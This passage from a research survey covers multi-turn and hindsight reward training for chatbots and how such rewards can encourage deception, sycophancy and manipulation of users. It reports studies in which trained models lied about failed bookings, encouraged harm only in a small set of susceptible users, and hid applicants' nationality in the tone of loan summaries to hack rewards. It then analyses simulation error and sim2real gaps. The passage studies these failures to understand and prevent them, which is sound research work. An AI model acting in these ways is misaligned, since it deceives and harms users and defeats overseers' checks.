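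In HaluEval, the model judges whether a given text contains a hallucination and answers yes or no, so the benchmark tests recognition more than honesty. The scores of 0.50 and 0.51 after training on immediate ratings are about what guessing would achieve if the two answers are equally common. A model that has learned to tell customers "yes" might also answer "yes" too often on this test. Similarly, hindsight training may have made the model more cautious in general, which would explain both fewer unsupported answers and more refusals to disclose email addresses. The benchmarks can't distinguish such general habits from a deeper commitment to the truth.

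### False claims that an outcome exposes

For misleading statements about checkable facts, the evidence from simulated customers and from people points the same way. When the developer knows the facts, it is also possible to skip the outcome and score the listener's beliefs directly. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this with a simulated seller who tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller knows the truth about five features. Write $\phi_i$ for the truth about feature $i$ (1 if the house has it, 0 if not), $b_i$ for the buyer's belief from 0 to 1, and $n$ for the number of messages from the seller. The researchers' measure, *belief misalignment*, is

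$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i \big|\phi_i - b_i^{\text{end}}\big| - \sum_i \big|\phi_i - b_i^{\text{start}}\big|\right)$$

Suppose the house has no garage, and the buyer's belief that it has one starts at 0.5. A misleading remark that raises the belief to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the bracketed term, even if the remark is literally true. An honest answer that lowers the belief to 0 subtracts 0.5. In 60 dialogues, this measure correlated better with human ratings of deception (0.79) than a count of deceptive messages did (0.67).

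The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with several algorithms, including KTO, which learns from examples marked good or bad, and REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. Task reward measures how well the seller achieved its goal. The reported misalignment scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
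| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, belief misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| REINFORCE, belief misalignment only | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, belief misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

What the reward measured mattered more than whether it covered the whole conversation. With the same algorithm, a reward for persuading the buyer left misalignment at 0.44, while a reward for accurate beliefs lowered it to 0.28. Telling a model to be truthful did not reliably reduce misalignment. A 70-billion-parameter Llama with that instruction scored 0.75, worse than any model in the table.

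The paper's headline reduction of 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned version comes from PPO. The percentage depends on where the rescaling puts zero, since the raw measure is negative whenever the buyer ends up better informed. PPO also optimised the measure used for testing, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the model that reports the buyer's beliefs.

Task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40 under PPO, but training for honesty may not be the cause, because task reward fell just as far in the run that rewarded only the task. That run evidently failed to optimise task reward, so it can't show how deceptive a model would become if it learned to sell well. Imitating filtered dialogues cut misalignment to 0.25 without any loss in task reward, so some of the benefit is available without reinforcement learning.

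### Agreement with opinions

TrustLLM's sycophancy score measures how much a model's answers change when the user's stated preferences change. Training on immediate ratings raised it from 0.685 to 0.700, and training with hindsight lowered it to 0.667. Liang and colleagues report no error margins for these scores. If the score is the share of answers that changed, the difference between 0.700 and 0.667 would reach two standard errors only with about 1,600 independent test items per model. Even if the difference is real, the hindsight-trained model remained almost as sycophantic as the original.

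The shopping task gave the model little reason to become less sycophantic, because the customer would have ended up with the same television even if a reply had praised their taste or agreed with their politics. Shapira and colleagues' analysis of how ratings amplify sycophancy also predicts little improvement, since the judge received no information that would change its choice between an agreeing reply and a disagreeing one.

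Hindsight should work better on false beliefs that affect a decision. If a customer wrongly insists that all televisions above \$1,000 have 8K and the chatbot agrees, buying one can expose the error. The RLHS paper does not test such cases. Opinions are harder to handle this way because there may be no fact for an outcome to reveal.

Training aimed directly at sycophancy has produced larger changes. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to models' reasoning steps and reports improvements in truthfulness of 31.9% to 46.4% over their sycophantic behaviour. Asking models to check their answers or the question improved truthfulness by only 1.6% to 3.6%. These figures can't be compared with TrustLLM's because they come from a different test, but they suggest that sycophancy is not especially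 resistant to training when the reward targets it.

A downstream reward can also encourage sycophancy. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their employer, Slingshot AI. They trained a model on real conversations to predict 39 later behaviours, such as whether the user would agree with the chatbot, report an insight or return within a few days. In simulated conversations, the system wrote four candidate replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to lead to the best behaviour.

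Choosing replies only for predicted user agreement raised the estimated chance that the user would return by 1.47 percentage points over random choice. Choosing them for a balanced mixture of 26 behaviours raised it by 1.54 points. Agreement alone therefore achieved 95% of the gain, and a developer looking only at predicted returns would have seen almost no difference between the two methods. With agreement alone, simulated users also agreed 8.6 points more often and wrote 2.4 fewer words per message.

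Zhu and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, but their measure counts users agreeing with the chatbot, and users may agree because the chatbot is right. The same ambiguity affects later results. When they trained a model on the balanced mixture, user agreement fell by 4.1 points in the best-performing version, and they could not tell whether the model had become less sycophantic or had a weaker relationship with its users. In a live test of a trained model, agreement rose.

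A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained a newer model on a downstream reward and then directly tested whether it agreed with users' false beliefs or opinions. The closest available measurement is the small change in Llama-3-8B's TrustLLM results.

### Emotional validation with late or hidden harm

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether they did anything wrong in a quarrel with their sister, and the assistant says they were entirely in the right. The user feels better for the rest of the conversation and doesn't apologise, and six months later the two are no longer speaking. A rollout of a few turns includes the user's relief but not the estrangement. Even if the sister would have accepted an apology, the user may never find out, so a year later they could still honestly report that the advice was good.

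Rewards based on the user's mood can't distinguish harmless comfort from harmful reassurance when both make the user feel better. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) describes a model trained with such rewards. A simulated user continues the conversation after each of two replies, and GPT-4o-mini labels the user at each turn as feeling worse, the same or better, or as having solved the problem. The reply with the better emotional results becomes the preferred one in DPO training. *MICA* also gives credit for delayed gains in the user's state. Looking further ahead helps when a supportive reply takes time to work, but it doesn't separate comfort from harmful reassurance if the user feels better after both.

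The simulated users' goals can make this worse. *RLVER* (2025) trains empathetic assistants with rewards based on users' emotions. In 66 of its 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the assistant to agree. A reward based on that user's feelings would presumably favour agreement whoever was at fault. Other scenarios have the opposite effect, with 66 users who want help reflecting on their own part in the incident and another 66 who want a critical analysis of it.

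The experiments with Ash show that lower expressed distress can be a misleading sign of improvement. When the system chose replies only for user agreement, simulated users expressed distress 2.9 percentage points less often. These users also wrote less, so Zhu and colleagues attribute such falls to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. When the system chose replies for signs of therapeutic progress, users reported insights 1.0 point more often and wrote longer messages, but they also expressed negative emotions 1.0 point more often. A reward for immediate relief would therefore have penalised those replies.

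Training on longer conversations doesn't by itself correct for a faulty reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much newer model than those in the RLHS experiments, as a counsellor. It wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. A reward model based on psychologists' preferences scored each reply, and training used the average score for the whole conversation. The scores kept rising, but results on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, improved at first and then declined. The same had happened when the researchers trained on single replies.

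This is a negative result for longer conversations, but it only partly tests downstream rewards. The judge scored each reply on the conversation up to that point, not on how the patient fared afterwards. The researchers also didn't measure sycophancy. The habits they found were mostly formulaic, such as asking several questions in one reply. MindEval scores stayed high when the researchers used another language model to detect such habits during training and penalised them.

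## Incentives to influence the user

A reply can raise a conversation's final score by helping the user get a better result, or by changing what the user wants, expects or bothers to check. Developers adopt downstream rewards to credit help whose benefits appear only later in the conversation, but the same calculation also credits influence over the user that raises later scores. This is the main objection in principle to the approach.

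### The argument and the objections to it

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A downstream reward credits a reply with its whole effect on the final score, whichever path that effect takes.
2. Some paths run through the user's beliefs, wishes or willingness to continue.
3. Training can find those paths.
4. Looking further ahead can therefore reward manipulation that an immediate reward would not.

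Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a simple example. An AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who currently hates them. The first one lowers the system's reward by 100 points but makes him a believer, and each one after that raises it by 100. A system that considers only the next step doesn't show him any. Over two steps the loss and the gain cancel, and over three or more the system does best by converting him. The researchers also prove a general version for users with two possible sets of preferences. If influence is permanent and raises the average reward from then on, it becomes the best strategy once the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss occurs only once.

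A developer can choose a score that closes some of the paths by which influencing the user raises the reward. CollabLLM's task score uses a fixed reference, so the model gains nothing by talking the simulated user into wanting a different document. RLHS removes the gain from inflating the user's expectations. The claim that every path counts still holds for any path the developer overlooks, and for parts of a reward without a fixed standard, such as CollabLLM's interactivity score.

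A path through the user's mind also isn't necessarily manipulative. An honest answer about a television works by changing the customer's beliefs, and Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a tutor or a therapy chatbot. But the score has to distinguish good influence from bad, and the numbers in Bob's example would fit equally well if he were glad of the change.

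Whether training finds such paths depends on the algorithm and the simulated user. An assistant cannot learn to change a user's goal from a simulated user whose goal never changes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested longer horizons directly by optimising up to 10 steps ahead, and saw no significant increase in harm over one or two steps. They attribute this negative result to unstable training and expect better algorithms to make manipulation more effective.

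A longer horizon can remove an incentive to manipulate. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses trust later, so a recommender optimized only for the next click will favor it, while one optimized over a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But later harm deters manipulation only if it lowers the score. For example, a user who never learns that an apology would have mended a quarrel with their sister has no reason to lower the rating.

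Despite these objections, the outcome is still possible, but how likely it is depends heavily on what the developer chooses to score.

### Three replies under four scores

Suppose a user wants a report comparing five laptops and will buy one of them. They need a battery that lasts ten hours. The developer could score the conversation by the user's satisfaction at the end, by engagement (how long the user talks or whether they return), by how well the report matches a fixed reference, or by true utility, which here depends on whether the laptop they buy meets their stated needs. Three replies could exploit some of these scores:

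- *An easier goal:* the assistant persuades the user that battery life hardly matters, then compares the laptops on price alone.
- *Lower expectations:* it warns that the available data are poor and the report will be rough, although it expects to write a good one.
- *Less checking:* it assures the user that there is no need to look up the figures.

| Reply | Final satisfaction | Engagement | Match with fixed reference | True utility |
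|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier goal | Rewards it if the user is persuaded | Unclear: less to discuss, but a contented user may return | Penalises it | Penalises it if the laptop fails the original requirement |
| Lower expectations | Rewards it | Little effect, unless the user gives up | No effect | No effect if the user buys the same laptop |
| Less checking | Rewards it if errors stay hidden | Rewards it if checking would have ended the chat | Penalises it if checking would have corrected the report | Penalises it if checking would have led to a better purchase |

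Ratings collected after the result can reward the assistant for lowering the user's expectations, which is the opposite of the problem that RLHS addresses. Suppose a user's final rating equals the quality of the report plus half the difference between its quality and the quality they expected. A report of quality 0.7 then gets 0.6 from a user who expected 0.9, and 0.85 from one who expected 0.4. The assistant could lower expectations by warning that the data may be poor, but an assistant with real doubts about the data would give the same warning. To tell the two apart, the developer would have to compare the assistant's warnings with how the reports turn out.

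A model can raise its score by discouraging checks, even when the score is mostly factual. In CollabLLM's maths task, 200 tokens of checking lower the score by 0.1 points until the length penalty reaches its cap. Together, the task score and penalty therefore reward skipping the check unless it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. That threshold may be reasonable for homework, but it is far too high for a dosage calculation.

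True utility comes out best in the table, provided that the developer can calculate it and knows which needs to use.

### Whose preferences count

An assistant can change the needs a user states. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied with it.

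Judging everything by the user's final preferences gives the assistant what Carroll and colleagues call "carte blanche" for influence. Under this rule, the assistant is rewarded for converting Bob even with a horizon of one step, because Bob scores the outcome after his preferences have changed. A final satisfaction rating has this flaw, and so does a hindsight rating if the advice has changed the user's standards along with their decision.

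CollabLLM avoids Alice's problem by fixing the user's goal in advance, and the RLHS formula does the same by holding preferences constant. But fixed preferences give bad results when people have good reasons to change their minds. If a user accepts sound advice to drop a weak section from an article, the draft moves further from the reference and loses BLEU points. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when scoring starts, the highest-scoring policy keeps him a believer and reconverts him whenever he has doubts. Derek, another of the paper's examples, wants to be a poet, and an assistant that optimizes for that ambition will make him one and keep him writing even after he has come to hate it.

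The paper compares eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and each either permits some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious rules accepts an assistant only if every version of the user it could produce would prefer having it to having no assistant. In Bob's case, only an assistant that does nothing passes. A developer has to decide which changes of mind a particular product may encourage, and can't avoid that choice by looking for a more neutral formula.

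### Rewarding continued use

Engagement is the easiest of the four scores to collect because users produce it by continuing to chat. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used it on Chai, an app for chatting with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained a reward model on real chats to predict whether the user would keep writing. The chatbot, based on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, then wrote four candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This downstream reward covers only a short stretch of the dialogue. In one version, a reply counted as engaging only if the user sent at least two more messages.

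Their tests on live users lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A month-long test compared three things a reward model could predict, each measured against the same chatbot without a reward model:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
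| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The error margins on the last column are about 4.5 points. Predicting continuation lengthened conversations the most but did the least to bring people back, so which replies count as best depends on the measure of engagement. Neither measure shows whether the app did users any good, because someone who enjoys the chats and someone who has come to depend on them look the same in this data.

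Approval and engagement can also conflict. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love" reactions, which users often gave to affectionate goodbyes. When the researchers weighted this signal heavily, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, which may have shortened some conversations.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar trouble with a commercial chatbot. Users often skipped the thumbs-up button after an early clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to press it at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The developers concluded that predictions of thumbs and continued use were unsuitable as direct training rewards and used them only as extra scores for ranking sample replies. A downstream reward that passed the final approval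 back to the earlier question would fix the first problem, but it would also credit earlier turns for approval won by flattery.

Sales are another possible target, but they don't reliably track quality either. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *TRACER* that better replies in simulated marketing conversations did not necessarily persuade more customers. Zhu and colleagues predict 39 behaviours of mental health users. They say tracking so many lets a developer see which behaviour is driving the score and reverse its sign. This helps only with influence that affects at least one of those behaviours.

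### Manipulation aimed at a few users

In their main experiments, Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models supplied the users' ratings, and the researchers used KTO to train the model on those ratings. The 128,000 starting prompts covered four situations.

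| Situation | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | To encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who wanted encouragement |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |
| Help with a booking | 2 | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice about a risky action | 2 | To leave out the dangers so that the user would go ahead |

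These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned them too.

The researchers then made the therapy users more realistic. Only 2% would now reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sensible advice. The model learned to tell the groups apart, giving harmful encouragement to the 2% and treating everyone else properly. The descriptions of the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without that hint. Harm this rare is hard to find. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The model also scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

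Mixing in safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when that data made up 75% of the training set. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better and stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success. But the assistant then began questioning whether users really wanted to travel, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. This is the easier-goal reply from the laptop example, which the assistant learned during training without anyone suggesting it.

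The experiments are good evidence that training can teach a model to gain reward by influencing the user, at least when the simulated users are open to manipulation. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of scoring a turn by its later consequences. The therapy and political conversations lasted one turn, so an immediate reward was enough to produce the harm. Only the experiment on advice about risky actions depended on what happened after the user acted, and the researchers call that set-up unrealistic because users who took the risk always had a good experience.

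Later work has broadened the concern but done less to test longer horizons. *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulates long series of connected tasks, observed that worries about deception over long interactions had gone largely untested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that replacing users with an automated judge doesn't necessarily help. When the judge's instructions described supportiveness as validation or deference, GRPO could amplify this into sycophancy. Research on better simulated users may also miss the problem. *MIMESIS* (2026), a method for training such users, measures realism and task performance but not effects on users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare.

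### Optimising one step at a time

The clearest evidence that looking ahead can itself cause harm comes from experiments without users. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the developer would not want. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is designed to prevent reward hacks that need several steps, such as disabling a check and later exploiting its absence.

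Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected sum of present and future rewards. When choosing action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, MONA maximises only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval of an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be later. The AI system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. The paper proves that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

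In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA, which used the same scores but gave the test-writing step no credit for the code-writing step, led to lower measured reward but better code.

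In another experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. After ordinary training, the model's summaries never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through their tone, making the same finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the model was trained with MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality.

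CollabLLM with DPO also optimises one step at a time, but it judges each step by simulated outcomes, and Farquhar and colleagues show that this can bring the hacking back. They scored each loan summary by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the decision. The model being trained learned to use the summary's tone to signal the applicant's nationality to the fixed copy. CollabLLM's offline data come from a similar procedure, in which GPT-4o continues the conversation after each candidate reply.

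The paper ranks six sources of approval from safest to least safe, starting with an overseer's own predictions. Simulations in which the AI system carries out the later steps, including CollabLLM's online variants, come fifth, just above ordinary reinforcement learning. A system still cannot learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out, so unrealistic simulated users whose goals never change offer some protection against it learning to influence those goals. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces a simpler grid-game experiment from the paper, treats the safe amount of outcome information in approval as an open problem.

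### When to trust foresight and when to trust hindsight

Liang and colleagues regard foresight as the part of a rating that an assistant can corrupt, whereas MONA relies on foresight for its safety. But the RLHS judge depends on the chatbot for product information, while MONA works best with an overseer who understands the task independently. An overseer with the product listing would reject a false claim about 8K without simulating a purchase.

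RLHS and MONA also address different failures. The false claim is a reward hack in a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't prevent such hacks, giving sycophancy as an example. They accept that RLHS targets this kind of failure, but argue that hindsight allows hacks that take several steps. Suppose the chatbot first persuades the customer that 8K is pointless and then sells them a 4K television. The purchase meets the customer's new standard, so a judge who adopts that standard has no reason to object. An overseer who remembers the original request could refuse to approve the persuasion when it happens.

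Hindsight is the better choice when the judge depends on the assistant for information, the outcome soon reveals the relevant facts, and the assistant can't alter those facts or the standard for judging them. The shopping experiments meet these conditions almost perfectly. Foresight is better when a knowledgeable overseer can evaluate each reply but the assistant could influence how people judge the result. However, the assistant then won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback outweighed the benefit for the systems of early 2025, so they recommended closer monitoring instead and reserved MONA mainly for much more capable systems.

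Long-term emotional support meets neither set of conditions. An overseer reading one reassuring message can't easily tell whether it will help the user recover or make them dependent. By the time the outcome is known, months of conversation may have changed what the user considers a good life.

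## Errors in the simulated future

Most of the downstream rewards described so far come from simulated conversations and purchases. If real users would have reacted differently, a reply can receive the wrong reward. *Simulation error* is the difference between the reward computed from simulated futures and the reward that real users would produce.

### Where simulation error comes from

A simulated future can go wrong in five ways:

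- *The user's words.* Asked who an article is for, a simulated user describes the audience in two clear sentences. A person might type "anyone really".
- *The user's decisions.* The simulated user keeps chatting when a person would have left, or buys a product that a person would have looked up first.
- *The outcome.* The outcome simulator may overrate a product or miss a side effect. Replacing the RLHS outcome simulator with a much smaller model cost little, but there the result depended on a single product feature.
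- *The judge's score.* Even if the conversation is realistic, the judge may like it more than the user would have.
- *The change in the policy.* A simulator may be accurate for the original assistant's conversations but not for those the assistant has after training.

Training tends to make the last problem worse. It favours replies with a high estimated value, which can come from overestimation as well as real quality. The assistant therefore drifts towards conversations where the simulator's errors make its replies look better than they are. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound with a separate term for this drift. The term grows as the evaluated policy moves away from the one that produced the simulator's training data.

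Stopping rollouts after $w$ turns and averaging only a few of them would cause errors even with a perfect simulator. More rollouts reduce the sampling noise but not the simulation error, so if the simulated user is unrealistically patient, the estimate stays biased even after a thousand conversations.

### How far off the value of a reply can be

Suppose we score one reply using a fixed judge and a fixed policy for later turns. Suppose also that at every point in the conversation, the distribution of the simulated user's next message is within $\varepsilon$ of a real user's in *total variation*. This is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if every simulated user answers a question but 20% of real users leave instead, the distance is 0.2. Let $D$ be the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores.

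Now replace the simulated user with a real one, one turn at a time. Write $H_j$ for the expected score when a real user writes the first $j$ messages and the simulator writes the rest. Then $H_0$ is the simulated value $\hat{Q}$, and $H_w$ is the value $Q$ with real users throughout the window. $H_{j-1}$ and $H_j$ differ only in who writes message $j$. That change moves at most $\varepsilon$ of the probability, which can change the average score by at most $\varepsilon D$. Adding up the $w$ steps gives

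$$|\hat{Q} - Q| \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{w} |H_{j-1} - H_j| \;\le\; w\,\varepsilon\,D$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $w = 2$ and $D = 1$, the value of a reply can be off by up to 0.4. The simulator can therefore rank two replies wrongly even when their true values differ by almost 0.8, because it may overrate the worse one by 0.4 and underrate the better one by 0.4.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this kind of result the *simulation lemma*. One version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits the error into mistakes about what happens at each step and mistakes about the reward. When a conversation gets a single final score, the judge's error is added only once, so if the judge misrates each conversation by at most $\delta$, the bound becomes $w\varepsilon D + \delta$.

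The bound is slightly loose because it counts some of the same probability twice. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the real and simulated futures still overlap. At least $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap survives each turn, so at least $(1-\varepsilon)^w$ remains at the end. Applied to a single final score, their argument gives

$$|\hat{Q} - Q| \;\le\; D\,\big(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^w\big)$$

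In the example, this lowers the largest possible error from 0.4 to 0.36, and the margin within which a ranking can be wrong from 0.8 to 0.72. Suppose users who stay score 1 and users who leave score 0. If all simulated users stay but 20% of the remaining real users leave at each of two turns, the simulated value is 1 and the real value is 0.64, so the error reaches the full 0.36.

CollabLLM's score can range from −1 to 2, so $D$ is 3 and the error can reach 1.08 with the same $\varepsilon$ and $w$. In its coding data, the scores of preferred and rejected replies differed by only 0.28 on average. To guarantee the right order for two replies that far apart, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.02. The bound therefore doesn't show whether CollabLLM ranks replies correctly.

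Applying the bound also requires deciding which messages count as the same. Two people rarely phrase a request identically, so if exact wording mattered, $\varepsilon$ would be close to 1 for any simulator. A useful measure would treat messages as the same when they lead to the same later conversation and score.

A second practical difficulty is that $\varepsilon$ has to hold for every conversation the trained assistant might have, but researchers can measure it only on conversations they have already collected. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that, since bounds like Lobel and Parr's are already tight, progress must come from changing how the simulator learns.

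### Which errors cancel

Training mostly compares replies, so an error matters only if it affects them differently. Write $e(y)$ for the simulation error in the value of reply $y$. Then

$$\hat{Q}(y) - \hat{Q}(y') = \big[Q(y) - Q(y')\big] + \big[e(y) - e(y')\big]$$

A judge who adds 0.1 to every conversation changes nothing, and neither does a simulated user whose politeness raises all scores equally.

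Simulated users who are too patient bias the comparison between replies, because their extra patience helps replies that ask questions more than replies that answer. In the earlier made-up example of an ambiguous request, guessing was worth 0.75 and asking was worth 0.80, assuming every user answered the question. Suppose a share $q$ of real users leave when asked, which scores 0. Asking is then worth $0.8(1-q)$, and guessing becomes the better reply once $q$ exceeds about 6%. If users also leave at the same rate after a wrong guess, guessing is worth $0.75 - 0.25q$, and the threshold rises only to about 9%. Asking still loses more because half of the guesses are right, and those users get what they wanted before they can lose patience.

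Other errors make asking questions score lower than it should. A simulated user who states every requirement in the first message leaves the assistant nothing to ask about. One who explains clearly what was wrong with a guess makes guessing look safer than it is. Knowing that a simulator is "too easy" therefore isn't enough to predict which habits an assistant will learn from it.

### Choosing the window

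A longer window captures more of a reply's consequences but relies more on the simulator. At $w = 0$ there is no simulation error, but the score misses everything that happens later.

In the made-up example below, the missing turns could change the score by at most 1 at $w = 0$, and each extra turn halves that maximum. The simulation error is calculated from the tighter bound with $D = 1$.

| Window $w$ | Most the missing turns could change the score | Total possible error, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Total possible error, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
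|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

The total is lowest with a window of four turns for the accurate simulator and two or three for the inaccurate one. With the inaccurate simulator, a window of five is no better than a window of one. These totals are sums of worst cases, so the best window will be longer if errors in different turns partly offset each other.

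When Wu and colleagues compared windows, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in both training and testing. Their comparison could therefore show the benefit of looking further ahead, but not the harm of relying on a simulated user that differs from real ones.

### 31 simulators compared with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of that difference. It uses τ-bench, which tests an AI agent on customer service for airline bookings and retail orders, normally with a language model playing the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. Three separate groups of people each covered the full set of tasks, which gave 495 conversations and a measure of how much people differ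 from one another.

Their *User-Sim Index* averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how the user gives out information, how they handle clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. Each consists of simple counts, such as the share of messages containing a polite word. For a count of $M$ in the simulation and $H$ among people, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

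GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so it scores about 48 on that measure. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The last score compares how simulated and real customers answered a survey about the agent.

| Component | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
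|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 40.6 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.7 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 70.2 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 73.7 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 87.7 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **72.1** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 models. GPT-4o-mini came sixth, ahead of many models that are more capable, including Gemini-3.1-Pro at 61.7 and Claude-Opus-4 at 59.2. Outside the GPT family, models with greater general capability were not reliably better simulated users.

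The index is a poor guide to simulation error in a reward. More than two-fifths of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from communication style, which may have little effect on whether a task succeeds. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored only 61.9 overall, yet the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people only slightly more than the rates for two groups of people differed from each other. A developer who rewards task success should care more about how closely success rates match than about politeness. The counts are also averages over many conversations, so a simulator could match them while producing users who are all alike.

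#### How the simulated customers behaved

The simulated customers were wordier and more cooperative than people. The table gives the share of customer messages with each feature.

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggests a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

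In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. When things went wrong, people sometimes became blunt or accusatory, while the simulated customers tended to redirect the agent politely. However, the researchers counted emotional and accusatory words in all messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

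Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The four models trained specifically to imitate users or write like humans made it look worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex role-playing instructions, not to greater realism. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

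The researchers also tried to fix the behaviour with a better prompt, which corrected some habits but made others worse. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, and push back after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one small experiment, so it doesn't rule out a better prompt.

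#### How they rated the agent

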